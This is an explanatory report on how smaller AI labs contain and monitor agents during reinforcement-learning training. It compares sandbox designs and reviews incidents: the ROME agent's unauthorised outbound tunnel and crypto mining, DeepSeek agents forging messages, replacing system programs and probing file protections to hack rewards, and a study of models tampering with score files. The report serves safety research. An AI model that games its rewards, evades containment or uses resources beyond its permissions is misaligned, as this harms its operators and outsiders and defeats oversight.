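# How Smaller Labs and University Groups Contain, Monitor and Report on the AI Agents They Train

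## What happens when a smaller lab trains an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or another program's interface. A chatbot asked to repair a program returns text, while an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error and tries again. Developers teach models to do this largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, software scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts happen on real machines, and a large training run can have thousands of copies of a partly trained model executing code at once, some of which can reach the internet.

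The frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) build the most capable models and have made public commitments about guarding them. Many other organisations now train agents too. They are "smaller labs" only relative to those four, and range from a professor with a few doctoral students to Chinese companies worth tens of billions of dollars. Much less is public about how they confine their agents, what they monitor during training and what they do when a run goes wrong.

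### One episode of a coding agent

In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear account of a single attempt at a task, which researchers call an episode or a rollout. They work at Amazon on the service that supplies its training runs with sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments meant to contain an agent's actions.

The episode begins when the training program loads a task. A coding task has four parts: a written description of a bug or missing feature, a code repository at a particular version, a set of tests, and a disk image with the software the repository needs. The service starts a sandbox from that image.

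The agent then starts work. The model runs outside the sandbox, on separate servers with graphics processors (GPUs). It writes a command, and a worker program passes the command to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes its next command. *TideSand* (2026) explains that the sandbox has to keep its files, running processes and memory from turn to turn because later steps build on earlier ones. In Amazon's sampled records, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetime idle, waiting for the model's next action.

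When the agent stops, the training program extracts the agent's changes and applies them to a clean copy of the code in a second sandbox. The tests run there, and their result becomes the score, or reward.

The reward then enters a formula. Amazon uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the trainer compares the attempts with one another. In the standard version, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an "advantage" of

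$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, regardless of how it passed, and each failing one gets about −0.58. The trainer adjusts the model to make the commands in the passing attempts somewhat more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

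The adjusted model then runs more episodes. The same loop of rollout, reward and update appears in Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, and in *Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba team's report on ROME, an agent whose training traffic tripped a company firewall. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, or about 26,000 per run. Each episode produces a transcript, the full record of the model's text, its commands and the results, and nobody reads that many transcripts as they come in.

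### Where harm can leave the experiment

Some problems start when a task image is loaded, because it can contain leftovers from whoever built it, including the answer. DeepSeek has agents build many of its training environments. As precautions, Huang and colleagues write, the builders and the agents being trained use separate accounts, and the platform strips residual data before it packs an environment for reuse. Someone also decides at loading what the sandbox may contact. A coding task may need some egress, or outgoing network traffic, for instance to download a software package. An allowlist permits traffic only to the destinations it names.

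An agent can do the most direct harm while its commands run. Code written by a model is untrusted, and if the sandbox allows it, that code can reach strangers' websites, other machines in the cluster, or the machine hosting the sandbox. The risk depends heavily on the kind of sandbox. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with its host machine, so a flaw in that kernel can put everything else on the machine at risk. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It is harder to break out of, but it starts more slowly and needs more memory. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one server, compared with 800 microVMs. Amazon uses containers, and Yan and colleagues say they "do not claim protection against a malicious co-tenant".

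An agent doesn't need bad aims to cause these problems. One DeepSeek agent ran an ordinary text search over its entire file system, and the search accessed a system file that triggered a bug in the kernel and crashed it.

The typical problem at grading is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. An agent at Amazon once used a test-configuration file to get past the tests, and the trainer now excludes such files from the changes it grades. DeepSeek's agents searched the platform's own logs for answers and the network for existing implementations of the code they were supposed to write. Such searches can make the score misleading, and they can also take an agent well outside its experiment.

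Cutting off network access, the simple remedy, also changes the scores. Yan and colleagues graded 500 supposedly correct reference solutions under different conditions. Fifteen received inconsistent verdicts, 11 of them when outgoing traffic was blocked. Those 11 are only about 2% of the tasks, and Amazon's current templates for coding tasks block the traffic anyway, after checking each task's reference solution under the same conditions. A lab without time for such checks has a reason to leave the connection open.

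The training update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned the score, including any shortcut that passed the tests. If the lab then publishes the model, every downloaded copy will have the same habit, and repairing the sandbox afterwards won't change those copies.

### Containment, monitoring and incident handling

Three practices address these risks. Containment covers everything that limits what an agent's actions can affect, including the sandbox, the network rules and keeping passwords and access keys out of the sandbox. Monitoring means examining transcripts and telemetry (automatic records of machine and network activity) during training, with a person or program able to act on the findings. Incident handling means stopping the run after something goes wrong, preserving the records, finding the cause, telling whoever was affected and perhaps publishing an account.

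A weakness in containment, monitoring or reporting tends to undermine the other two. In a live check, Amazon's engineers found that an unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside training sandboxes, because the sandboxes did not require callers to identify themselves. Such a program could have altered a grading sandbox and changed the reward. The engineers closed the gap by requiring an access token for each sandbox, but the service had kept no log of requests, so they could not tell whether anyone had already used it.

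### Who the smaller labs are

Smaller labs fall roughly into four groups: well-funded developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify), startups, nonprofits and university groups. Amazon doesn't fit easily into any of these groups because it is not small, but it is not one of the four frontier labs either.

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's research teams are the best-known open-weight developers, and they are small only compared with the frontier labs. DeepSeek had 160 people in early 2025 and has disclosed no newer figure, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*, but it raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in June 2026. The 150 openings included engineers for the computing systems that its agents run on. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans*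 (2026) adds that the company plans to at least double every department and has advertised jobs in data-centre construction. DeepSeek runs several units of its sandbox platform. One of them, with about 160 servers, handles some 3 million sandboxes a day, nearly as many as Amazon's service created in two weeks.

Moonshot has about 300 people and says it uses about 1% of the computing power of its larger peers, KrASIA reports. It still has substantial resources. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Caixin Global (2026) describes as a record for model size. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the company raised $3.5 billion that month at a valuation of $35 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Alibaba is larger still, and has said it would put more than 380 billion yuan, about $53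 billion, into cloud computing and AI, according to the Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025).

University groups have much less computing power than Amazon. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives a similar range of one to eight GPUs. Most of Amazon's runs used 16 GPUs of a recent high-end type, so an ordinary Amazon run would be out of reach for most professors.

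Startups such as Prime Intellect and nonprofits such as the Allen Institute for AI lie somewhere in between and vary too much for one figure to describe. 15 Research Lab's *15RL Survey* (2026) found that only 11% of 89 startups had a dedicated person or team for safety. The survey is weak evidence about training because 15 Research Lab is little known and the startups it covered build products with agents but may not train any themselves.

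Security support is harder to count than GPUs, but the number of authors on a paper gives a rough hint. DeepSeek's paper on its sandbox platform lists more than 120. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports a survey in which the median research project on foundation models, the large general-purpose models from which agents are made, had four contributors and lasted 123 days. Allen and Taufer describe researchers at universities with little administrative support acting as their own project managers, infrastructure planners and compliance staff. In a team of four, the person who configures the sandbox probably also designs the experiment and writes the paper, and probably nobody is on call at night.

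### Why this kind of training has spread

Four people can train an agent because others have already done the expensive parts, the first of which is building the base model. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba's Qwen family includes more than 460 open models, which have been downloaded 3 billion times. ROME and the agents in Amazon's runs all began as Qwen models. A group that starts from an open model like these pays only for the further training.

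The software for that training is often free too. Alibaba's team presents its RL framework, ROLL, and its sandbox manager, ROCK, as parts of an open system for others to build on. ROCK can apply a separate network policy to each sandbox. Amazon's engineers plan to release the main parts of their service.

Finally, labs can rent sandboxes. Yan and colleagues started with a hosted service from Amazon's own cloud division but left because it had only one sandbox size, could not load their task images and allowed 1,000 simultaneous sessions by default. One set of runs later needed up to 1,728. A group with four GPUs is unlikely to reach the session limit, but it could have just as much trouble loading its task images.

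A group that rents or downloads the pieces still has to establish who is responsible for confining the agent. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the documentation of four vendors whose models can use tools and found that only OpenAI offered a sandbox as a product of its own. The other three gave guidance and left customers to build the sandbox themselves, though this seems to slightly understate what Amazon provides, given the hosted service just mentioned. How well a small group confines its agent may therefore depend on which example configuration somebody copied on the first day.

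### What the evidence can show

Most public information comes from technical papers, code and incident reports, each of which misleads in a different way. Papers describe the best and latest version of a system. Yan and colleagues disclose which protections were in place when, and they added the access token and the filter on incoming connections only after the 122 runs that supply their headline figures. A reader who skipped that list would assume the runs had both protections.

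A framework's code shows its default settings, which are a reasonable but inconclusive clue to what a busy group runs. Incident reports exist only where someone noticed the incident and chose to publish it, so a lab that monitors its agents closely and reports incidents openly can look worse than one that does neither.

The larger bias is in which groups write about their infrastructure at all. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon publish long accounts of their sandboxes because the sandboxes are an engineering achievement. A university paper on a new training method may give its computing environment one line, or none. That silence is only weak evidence that the group took no precautions. The group may have blocked all outgoing traffic and not thought it worth mentioning, or it may never have considered the matter. For most small groups, a reader can tell only that a precaution wasn't reported,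 not whether it was taken.

A survey could separate the two, but no known survey covers how university groups or startups contain or monitor agents in training. The closest rigorous one, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, surveyed experts on what the leading companies should do, and 51 of the 92 invited responded. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed many AI researchers about their own projects, but to learn whether computing power was holding the work back. A similar survey with a few questions about sandboxes and logs would provide much of what the papers leave out.

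## What has gone wrong in these training runs?

The best-known incident involved ROME, the Alibaba team's coding agent, and the public account of it fills about a page of a long technical paper. DeepSeek has published a shorter list of things its agents did to the company's sandboxes. Researchers in China and Singapore have also tried to provoke misbehaviour during training to see how readily it appears. This evidence shows what kinds of things go wrong and how capable a model has to be before they do, but not how often they happen in ordinary training runs.

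### The ROME incident

ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at any one time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). Its developers trained it on more than a million transcripts. In their own tests, it solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, which is good for its size but not exceptional.

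The first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than the training software. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network. Others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations.

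The team assumed that it had an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own telemetry and its records of the RL episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. According to *Let It Flow*, the model's logs recorded the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

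The agent opened an unauthorised connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Many firewalls focus on incoming connections, so one opened from the inside can give an outsider a way past them. The agent also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which took computing power away from the run, raised its cost and exposed the company to legal trouble. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to finish the tasks.

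This account omits the date, the number of episodes, the amount of money mined, and whether anybody at the outside address used the connection. The team's sandbox manager could restrict each sandbox's outgoing traffic, but the account doesn't show whether those restrictions were on at the time.

It isn't certain that ROME was the agent involved. The team describes the behaviour as emerging "during iterative RL optimization", which suggests that it was ROME. However, the account appears in the paper's section on preparing training data, and it begins with the team generating transcripts from its tasks. Stronger "teacher" models, including Anthropic's Claude and a Qwen coding model with 480 billion parameters, had produced some of ROME's training transcripts by working in sandboxes. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental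 reasons* suggested that a teacher was responsible. If so, the team's RL training did not cause the behaviour, because the team was not training the teachers.

The team responded by changing the training data. It pooled the logs from its whole dataset and sorted the problems into safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness, the last of which includes hiding side goals and tampering with logs. It then gathered examples of such problems, some bought and some synthetic, and built a system to plant them in otherwise harmless tasks. In a code-editing task, for instance, the agent might come under subtle pressure to change protected system files because that looked like the quickest way to finish. The traps were placed in the prompt, the code repository or the tool descriptions. The team also produced exemplary transcripts of the agent avoiding the traps, for use in later training.

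This may well have helped, but the team's account of the incident gives no before-and-after figures and mentions no change to the network rules. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that the researchers had tightened the restrictions on the model, and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that someone had stopped ROME. Either could be true, but neither is in the team's description of what it did. Safety training affects only what the model chooses to do, so if the network rules stayed the same, a malicious program that the agent installed by accident could get out as easily as before.

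The team put the paper online on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, but the incident took more than two months to become widely known. The OECD's international incident database entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), is dated 7 March. When Axios asked the researchers and Alibaba for comment that month, neither responded immediately. The team deserves credit for publishing the episode, since it could easily have left it out. But the paper reported it in a section on the composition of training data, where few engineers would think to look for security warnings, and other labs with similar set-ups could have used the warning in January.

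### Was the agent really to blame?

Many readers doubted it. They suspected either an intruder on the training servers or malware that the agent had installed without recognizing it.

There are decent reasons for the suspicion. Mining is a common use for stolen cloud machines, and the security company Trend Micro has described several criminal groups that targeted Alibaba Cloud's servers to mine, using malware that tried to remove the preinstalled security software. The outside connection also looks more like an intruder's work than an agent's, because a new way into an Alibaba machine is very useful to an outsider but adds little for an agent that can already run commands there.

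Malicious software could have arrived in a package, one of the bundles of ready-made code that programmers and coding agents routinely install. A March 2025 report on The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud* page describes 20 Python packages that posed mostly as time-related tools and stole access credentials for cloud services. People downloaded them more than 14,100 times before they were removed. Those packages did not contain mining software, but it could arrive the same way. The ROME team drew material for its programming tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, so its sandboxes handled a lot of code written by strangers.

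The match between the traffic and the episodes is evidence against an independent intruder, who would have no reason to keep to the agent's schedule, but not against a malicious package, which would also become active when the agent installed it or ran code that used it. The recurrence across runs is also weak evidence that the agent was responsible. Alibaba Cloud warns customers that mining software tends to come back after an incomplete removal, and a contaminated task image would infect every run that loaded it.

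The logs are better evidence, and the team has seen them while its critics have not. But the published description, that the agent initiated "the relevant tool calls", is ambiguous. The agent could have run a command to start a mining program, or a command to install a package with a miner hidden inside. An intermediate possibility is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page and the agent obeys them. The agent would then have started the mining deliberately, but on someone else's instructions.

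The LessWrong discussion quotes a later explanation from a post on X and attributes it to Alibaba. According to the post, a model was asked to investigate unusual processor use on a server and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to "construct a suspicious process scenario". That would explain why mining came up, but it doesn't fit well with the paper. A simulation would not need to take GPUs away from training, one odd decision in an audit task would not obviously recur across several runs, and the post, as quoted, does not explain the outside connection.

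The post that opened the discussion, by contrast, claims much more than the evidence supports. It says the agent had concluded that money would help it complete its task, but the team reports no such reasoning. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under RL, which is a very vague phrase. RL also explains the mining rather poorly, because a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests and mining doesn't help it pass them. Training could reinforce mining by accident if the agent mined during attempts that also succeeded, but the reward wouldn't consistently favor it.

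The team could settle most of this by publishing a few redacted transcripts. If the model wrote the mining program itself, or went looking for one, and nothing it had read suggested doing so, that would be very strong evidence that the agent was responsible. If the transcript contained only a routine installation followed by strange traffic, a malicious package would be the most likely explanation.

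The account that received the mined cryptocurrency would also help show who was responsible. If every run used the same account, that would point to a criminal, especially if the account was already linked to known malware, whereas an account the agent had created during the episode would point to the agent. Knowing who owned the outside address would help too, if anyone could trace it. The simplest test is to replay the recorded commands in a fresh sandbox with no model attached. If an innocent-looking command still started the mining, the model hadn't chosen to mine.

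Based on what is public, the agent's commands probably caused the traffic, because the team first considered an outside attack and changed its mind after reading the logs. It is much less certain whether the model came up with the idea of mining. Whatever the explanation, containment failed, since something in the training environment reached places it shouldn't have, and the team found out from a cloud provider's firewall.

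### What DeepSeek's agents did

DeepSeek's record is less dramatic than ROME's and therefore easier to believe. Almost everything in it has an obvious cause. Huang and colleagues divide the problems into attempts to obtain answers improperly and damage to the machines the agents run on.

Agents looking for leaked answers in the platform's logs and on the network sometimes tried to tamper with the platform. They tried to forge messages from the user to the internal service that carries out the agents' commands. They also tried to replace a basic system program that the platform relied on, either to get around checks or to slip commands into later sessions. When DeepSeek restricted access to the relevant files and channels, one agent tried to access the protected contents through an obscure function of the file system. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced it to shut down.

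Agents also looked outside the sandbox for existing solutions. They scanned for reachable servers that held copies of public software, and used ordinary package services to download code they were supposed to write. Sometimes they installed a newer release of a package in case its developers had already added the missing feature. This might be a sensible way to save time in ordinary programming, but in training it obscures whether the agent can write the code itself. Huang and colleagues conclude that checking the final output can't reliably establish whether an agent solved the task as intended.

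The reward is enough to explain all of this, since a copied answer gets the same score as one the agent worked out itself. The explanation doesn't require the agent to resent its restrictions or want to get out.

Other failures had nothing to do with seeking answers. Besides the text search that crashed a kernel, Huang and colleagues describe an agent on a security task that was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine. The commands ran inside the agent's own container instead and crashed the kernel. Another agent started a command that prints the same text forever, and because the platform records all output, the recording grew to tens of gigabytes. On a shared server, a kernel crash can take down every other container, and the episodes running in those containers may then produce false scores.

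*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on this year's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, divides an incident into five steps that help in judging how serious such behaviour is: the agent takes a shortcut to a better score, gets past its containment, obtains access it can use, persists long enough to act, and avoids detection long enough to affect someone outside. DeepSeek's agents took the shortcut often enough for the company to build defences against it, and some of them tested the containment. Huang and colleagues report no case that harmed an outsider. ROME's agent got further, if the agent was in fact responsible, but nobody has reported a victim outside Alibaba.

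DeepSeek gives no frequencies either. At 3 million sandboxes a day, an event that occurs in one sandbox in a million would happen about three times a day on one unit of its platform. A lab that ran 26,000 sandboxes, roughly the average for one of Amazon's training runs, would have less than a 3% chance of seeing it. Most small groups may therefore never see some of the incidents DeepSeek describes. Others, such as searching for leaked answers, are probably common, because training rewards the agent for them.

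The company has added controls on files and network traffic, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these controls address only part of the problem and provide no general defence against destructive behaviour such as triggering kernel bugs.

### Experiments that gave models a motive

DeepSeek's agents mostly misbehaved in ways that raised their scores. In *The Missing Half* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the National University of Singapore and Tencent asked whether models would also do harm during training when the score gave them no reason to. They call the risk of such harm "implicit". For example, a model might alter the file that records its accuracy because it has read that developers will discard it if its accuracy is low.

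The researchers began with ordinary RL on Python programming problems. They then added a story about the model's situation to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. They wrote 108 of these prompts by hand, divided equally among three motives: the model's own interests, a conflict between its goals and somebody else's, and social pressure, such as a developer begging for help. They looked for harms such as tampering with files, using up memory or processor time, and sending data out over the network.

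The study's five risk levels depend on how much prompting the model needs, not on how bad the result is. At level 1, the prompt tells the model to do something harmful. At level 2, it only hints at a method. At level 3, it gives background information without suggesting what to do. Levels 1 to 3 have 36 prompts each. At level 4, the model comes across the background information in a file while it works, and at level 5, it has absorbed the information in earlier training.

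Each prompt gets its own short training run of at most 20 updates. The run scores 1 if the model produces any of the harms at any point, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran the ordinary models three times on each prompt. They ran the "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, only once because a full evaluation of those took about 750 GPU-hours. The results for the first three levels, as percentages averaged over the ten types of harm, were as follows.

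| Model | Level 1: instruction | Level 2: hint | Level 3: background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.2 | 37.2 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 72.2 | 27.2 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 68.3 | 18.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking mode) | 48.3 | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking mode) | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

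The figure in the abstract, 74.4%, is Llama-3.1-8B's score with background information alone. The next highest score at that level is 29.2%. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode scored 5.8%, which corresponds to harm on two of the 36 prompts in a single run, so one more or one fewer would have changed that result a lot.

The scoring also makes the percentages look more alarming than the behaviour behind them. With a batch size of 32, a run of 20 updates produces at least 640 programs, and one harmful program is enough for a score of 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that every program had the same independent chance $p$ of being harmful. A score of 74.4% would then require

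$$1-(1-p)^{640}=0.744,$$

which gives $p\approx 0.2\%$, or about one program in 500. The real chances must differ widely from prompt to prompt, so this is only an illustration. A rate of one in 500 would still be a serious matter in a run with tens of thousands of episodes, but it is a very different thing from a model that misbehaves three-quarters of the time.

The researchers wrote the prompts to give the model a motive, so none of these figures measures how often such behavior occurs in ordinary training. In one of the level 3 prompts, a developer called Danny explains that a better job depends on a score above 0.9, names the file that holds the score and says he wishes someone would help. Qwen3-14B solved the programming problem and then wrote 0.9 into the file. Another level 3 prompt describes a secret plan and a rival company, and includes the line "maybe you should do something for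 the competitor company", which seems to be more than background. Real training prompts rarely contain anything like it, and Zhang and colleagues expect such harms to occur only sporadically under current practice.

The Qwen models' low scores in thinking mode are also less reassuring than they look. The researchers read the outputs and found that these models concentrated on the programming problem and mostly ignored the system prompt. At level 4, the same background was instead in a file named as an important message, next to the file with the problem. On the level 3 stories, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 5.8% to 69.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 3.3% to 84.2%. The test instructions told the models to consider everything they found, which must account for some of the rise. But agents read files as part of their work, so for a lab that trains agents rather than models that only write code, the level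 4 result is probably more relevant.

It is less clear how much training contributed to these harms. Twenty small updates don't change a model much, and the harms usually appeared early, so the study may largely measure how the models would have responded to the same stories before training. In a longer test with one explicit instruction to leak data, the share of harmful attempts fell quickly when the reward depended only on the programming tests, because the models tended to write the harmful code instead of the solution and so failed. The share rose when the researchers added a second reward for following instructions, but that reward gave its highest marks to programs that carried out the harmful instruction. The rise shows that a carelessly combined reward can teach bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence about whether models develop such behaviour unaided.

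The level 5 test is similarly limited. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a small extra round of training on 100 documents, some of which contained the background, written as company news. Harm appeared later, during RL, when these documents made up 30% of the mixture, but never when they made up 10%. No realistic training set would contain close to either share.

### Are smaller models too weak to matter?

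A small group might reasonably argue that none of this applies to it, because its models are far behind the best, and a model that struggles to fix a bug is unlikely to break out of a sandbox, let alone into somebody else's network. This is partly right, since the most serious of the five steps, in which an agent gains access to other people's systems and keeps it without being noticed, requires real skill.

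Having weaker models doesn't protect smaller labs for long, however. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American government testers, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well below the frontier on cyber tasks but still completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A university group can download a model about as capable as that, although it will rarely have the hardware to train one.

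Such a group can train only models much smaller than the best open ones, so it is further behind the frontier than the lag of those models suggests. This is the strongest part of the case for relaxing, but most of the harms on record did not need a strong model. Zhang and colleagues got a model with 4 billion parameters to tamper with files. The ROME paper is almost a year old, and open models have improved since. Crashing a kernel with a text search takes no sophistication, and a clumsy agent may well do that sort of thing more often than a skilled one.

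Misbehaviour seems to be harder to spot in more capable models. In the data-leak test, weak models were easy to catch because their harmful code failed to solve the programming problem. Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to fit the harmful code into a working solution, which would pass the tests and earn the reward. A small lab's agents are therefore likely to be easier to catch, if someone monitors them.

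A lab may also run agents more capable than the model it is training. To get good examples for a small model, labs often have a large one do tasks in the same sandboxes, as the ROME team did with Claude. The sandboxes then have to contain a frontier model, even if the lab plans to release only the small one.

The damage also depends on the agent's surroundings. An agent with modest skills can do a great deal of harm in a container that holds a cloud password and has an open internet connection, but very little in a sealed virtual machine. A four-person group training weak models can reasonably skip the precautions that a frontier lab needs against a determined and skilful agent, but weak models don't justify leaving the password in the container.

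## How do they isolate the code their agents run?

Isolation methods vary widely, and the choice largely determines how much damage a bad command can do. DeepSeek chooses among four kinds of sandbox depending on the task, and Moonshot gives each agent its own small virtual machine. Some open training code runs whatever the model writes without a sandbox.

### The levels of isolation

With no isolation, the training program runs the model's code as an ordinary process under the researcher's own account. The code can do anything the researcher can, which usually includes reading access keys, deleting saved models and editing the file that records the scores. This approach is attractive because it needs no setup and the run spends no time starting sandboxes.

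The next step up is process limits, which let the operating system cap the time, memory and processor power that a process uses. They add almost no overhead and stop common accidents, such as a program that never ends, but they don't protect files or the network. Landlock, a fairly recent Linux feature, helps protect files by letting an ordinary program give up its own access to them without an administrator's help. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, cites a tool called landrun that applies Landlock to any Linux program.

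A container gives the agent its own set of files, its own list of running processes and usually its own network connection. The agent normally can't see what other containers are doing, and the container adds very little overhead. But the kernel, which the container shares with the host, enforces this isolation, so one serious kernel bug can undo it. A container also can't protect anything the lab puts inside it, such as a password or a folder shared with the host.

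Labs can make a container safer by restricting its system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel. There are several hundred kinds, and a typical program never uses most of them. A filter called seccomp can block the ones it doesn't need. Docker, the best-known container tool, applies such a filter by default. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, does not unless someone turns it on, so a lab that moves from Docker to Kubernetes can lose the filter without noticing. Amazon's sandboxes run on Kubernetes with no filter, and the agent's code runs as root, the administrator account, inside the container. Yan and colleagues list both among the gaps in their protection.

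gVisor goes further than a filter. It is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls itself, so that few of them reach the real kernel. The price is slower system calls and some software that doesn't work. Amazon's engineers had a more specific objection, which was that gVisor only partly supports the packet filter they use to block outgoing traffic. Adopting it could have weakened one protection to strengthen another. They have not measured how much it would slow their sandboxes.

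A microVM has its own kernel, so an agent that crashes or takes over that kernel affects only its own sandbox. To get further, it would have to break the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. DeepSeek and Moonshot both use Firecracker, a hypervisor that leaves out most of the devices a normal computer has and so gives an attacker fewer things to exploit. MicroVMs use extra memory and need hardware that allows virtualisation. They don't protect against a careless network rule or a password left inside the sandbox.

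Full virtual machines imitate a whole computer and can run graphical systems such as Android. They use the most resources, and they aren't obviously safer than microVMs, because imitating more devices takes more code, which may have bugs. Huang and colleagues rate the two equally for isolation. Labs seem to choose full virtual machines because of the software these machines can run.

None of these levels removes every risk. Zhang and colleagues point out that sandboxed code can still slow training with long computations, or make it fail by using too much memory or disk space. A lab therefore needs process limits even inside a microVM.

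### DeepSeek's platform

DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec) is the best-documented system of this kind. It offers four types of sandbox through one programming interface, and the program that requests a sandbox must specify the type.

The lightest type, FnCall, handles short jobs such as programming puzzles and tests of GPU code. It runs them in containers that DeepSeek starts in advance and reuses, with "best-effort" cleaning between jobs, so anything one job leaves behind could affect the next. That risk is reasonable for a ten-second puzzle but not for an agent that explores its surroundings. Ordinary containers handle software repair and general tool use. MicroVMs are for security tasks and agents that operate a computer, and full virtual machines are for Android and graphics.

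The matching is only a guide. It pairs security tasks with microVMs, but the agent that crashed a kernel by running its attack commands in the wrong place was working in a container.

DeepSeek adds a second barrier around its containers by running them inside large virtual machines. One virtual machine in its tests had 512 gigabytes of memory. An agent that breaks the kernel can harm the other containers in the same virtual machine, but it still hasn't reached the physical server. The company also keeps different users apart, which limits the damage further but prevents it from packing the servers as tightly. This seems a sensible compromise, because DeepSeek runs only one extra kernel for every few hundred or thousand containers, instead of one for each.

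Inside the containers, a Linux security feature called AppArmor controls which files and internal communication channels the agent's programs may use. The rules apply even when the agent runs as root. But they depend on DeepSeek's engineers anticipating what an agent will try, and at least one agent looked for a way around them.

The most valuable part of the design may be the separation between training and execution. DeepSeek trusts the GPU servers that hold the model and run the training software, but not the servers that run the sandboxes, because those execute code written by a model and may connect to outside networks. It isolates the two groups from each other on the network except for one gateway, which handles every request to create a sandbox or run a command. DeepSeek also checks the identity and permissions behind each request to create or delete a sandbox, including requests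 from the agents that build training environments. An agent can pass on part of its allowance of computing power, but it can't grant permissions it doesn't hold.

The ROME incident reached the training servers and their GPUs, which shows why the separation matters. Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes run on servers without training GPUs. An agent there could still waste processor time, but it would have to get through the gateway to reach the training hardware or the model.

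At Amazon, by contrast, Yan and colleagues trust the training program, the graders and the cluster's control software, but distrust the model's code and other teams' programs. Yet the sandboxes share a cluster with everything else, and the agent software connects to them directly. This arrangement is faster, but it makes isolation depend much more on individual network rules and access tokens.

### What stronger isolation costs

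DeepSeek's figures of 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server suggest that a microVM uses about four times as much of a server's capacity as a container. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of sandbox do different work, and Huang and colleagues call the figures demonstrated operating points rather than limits. Both figures are also well above an ordinary day's load. On one sampled day, the peaks on a server were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs.

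Memory accounts for much of the difference. A DeepSeek server has roughly 1.5 terabytes, or about half a gigabyte for each of 3,200 containers or two gigabytes for each of 800 microVMs. When a microVM reads a file, the host may keep one copy in memory and the microVM another. MicroVMs also tend to hold on to memory they have finished using. Half of DeepSeek's microVMs last longer than 15 minutes and one in a hundred more than three hours, so the waste persists. In a test, the company cut peak memory use by 40% by letting microVMs on the same server share one copy of common files, but peak processor use rose from about 27% to 41%.

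One unit of DeepSeek's platform has reached about 380,000 simultaneous sandboxes on roughly 160 servers. At 800 microVMs per server, the same peak would take 475 servers, about three times as many.

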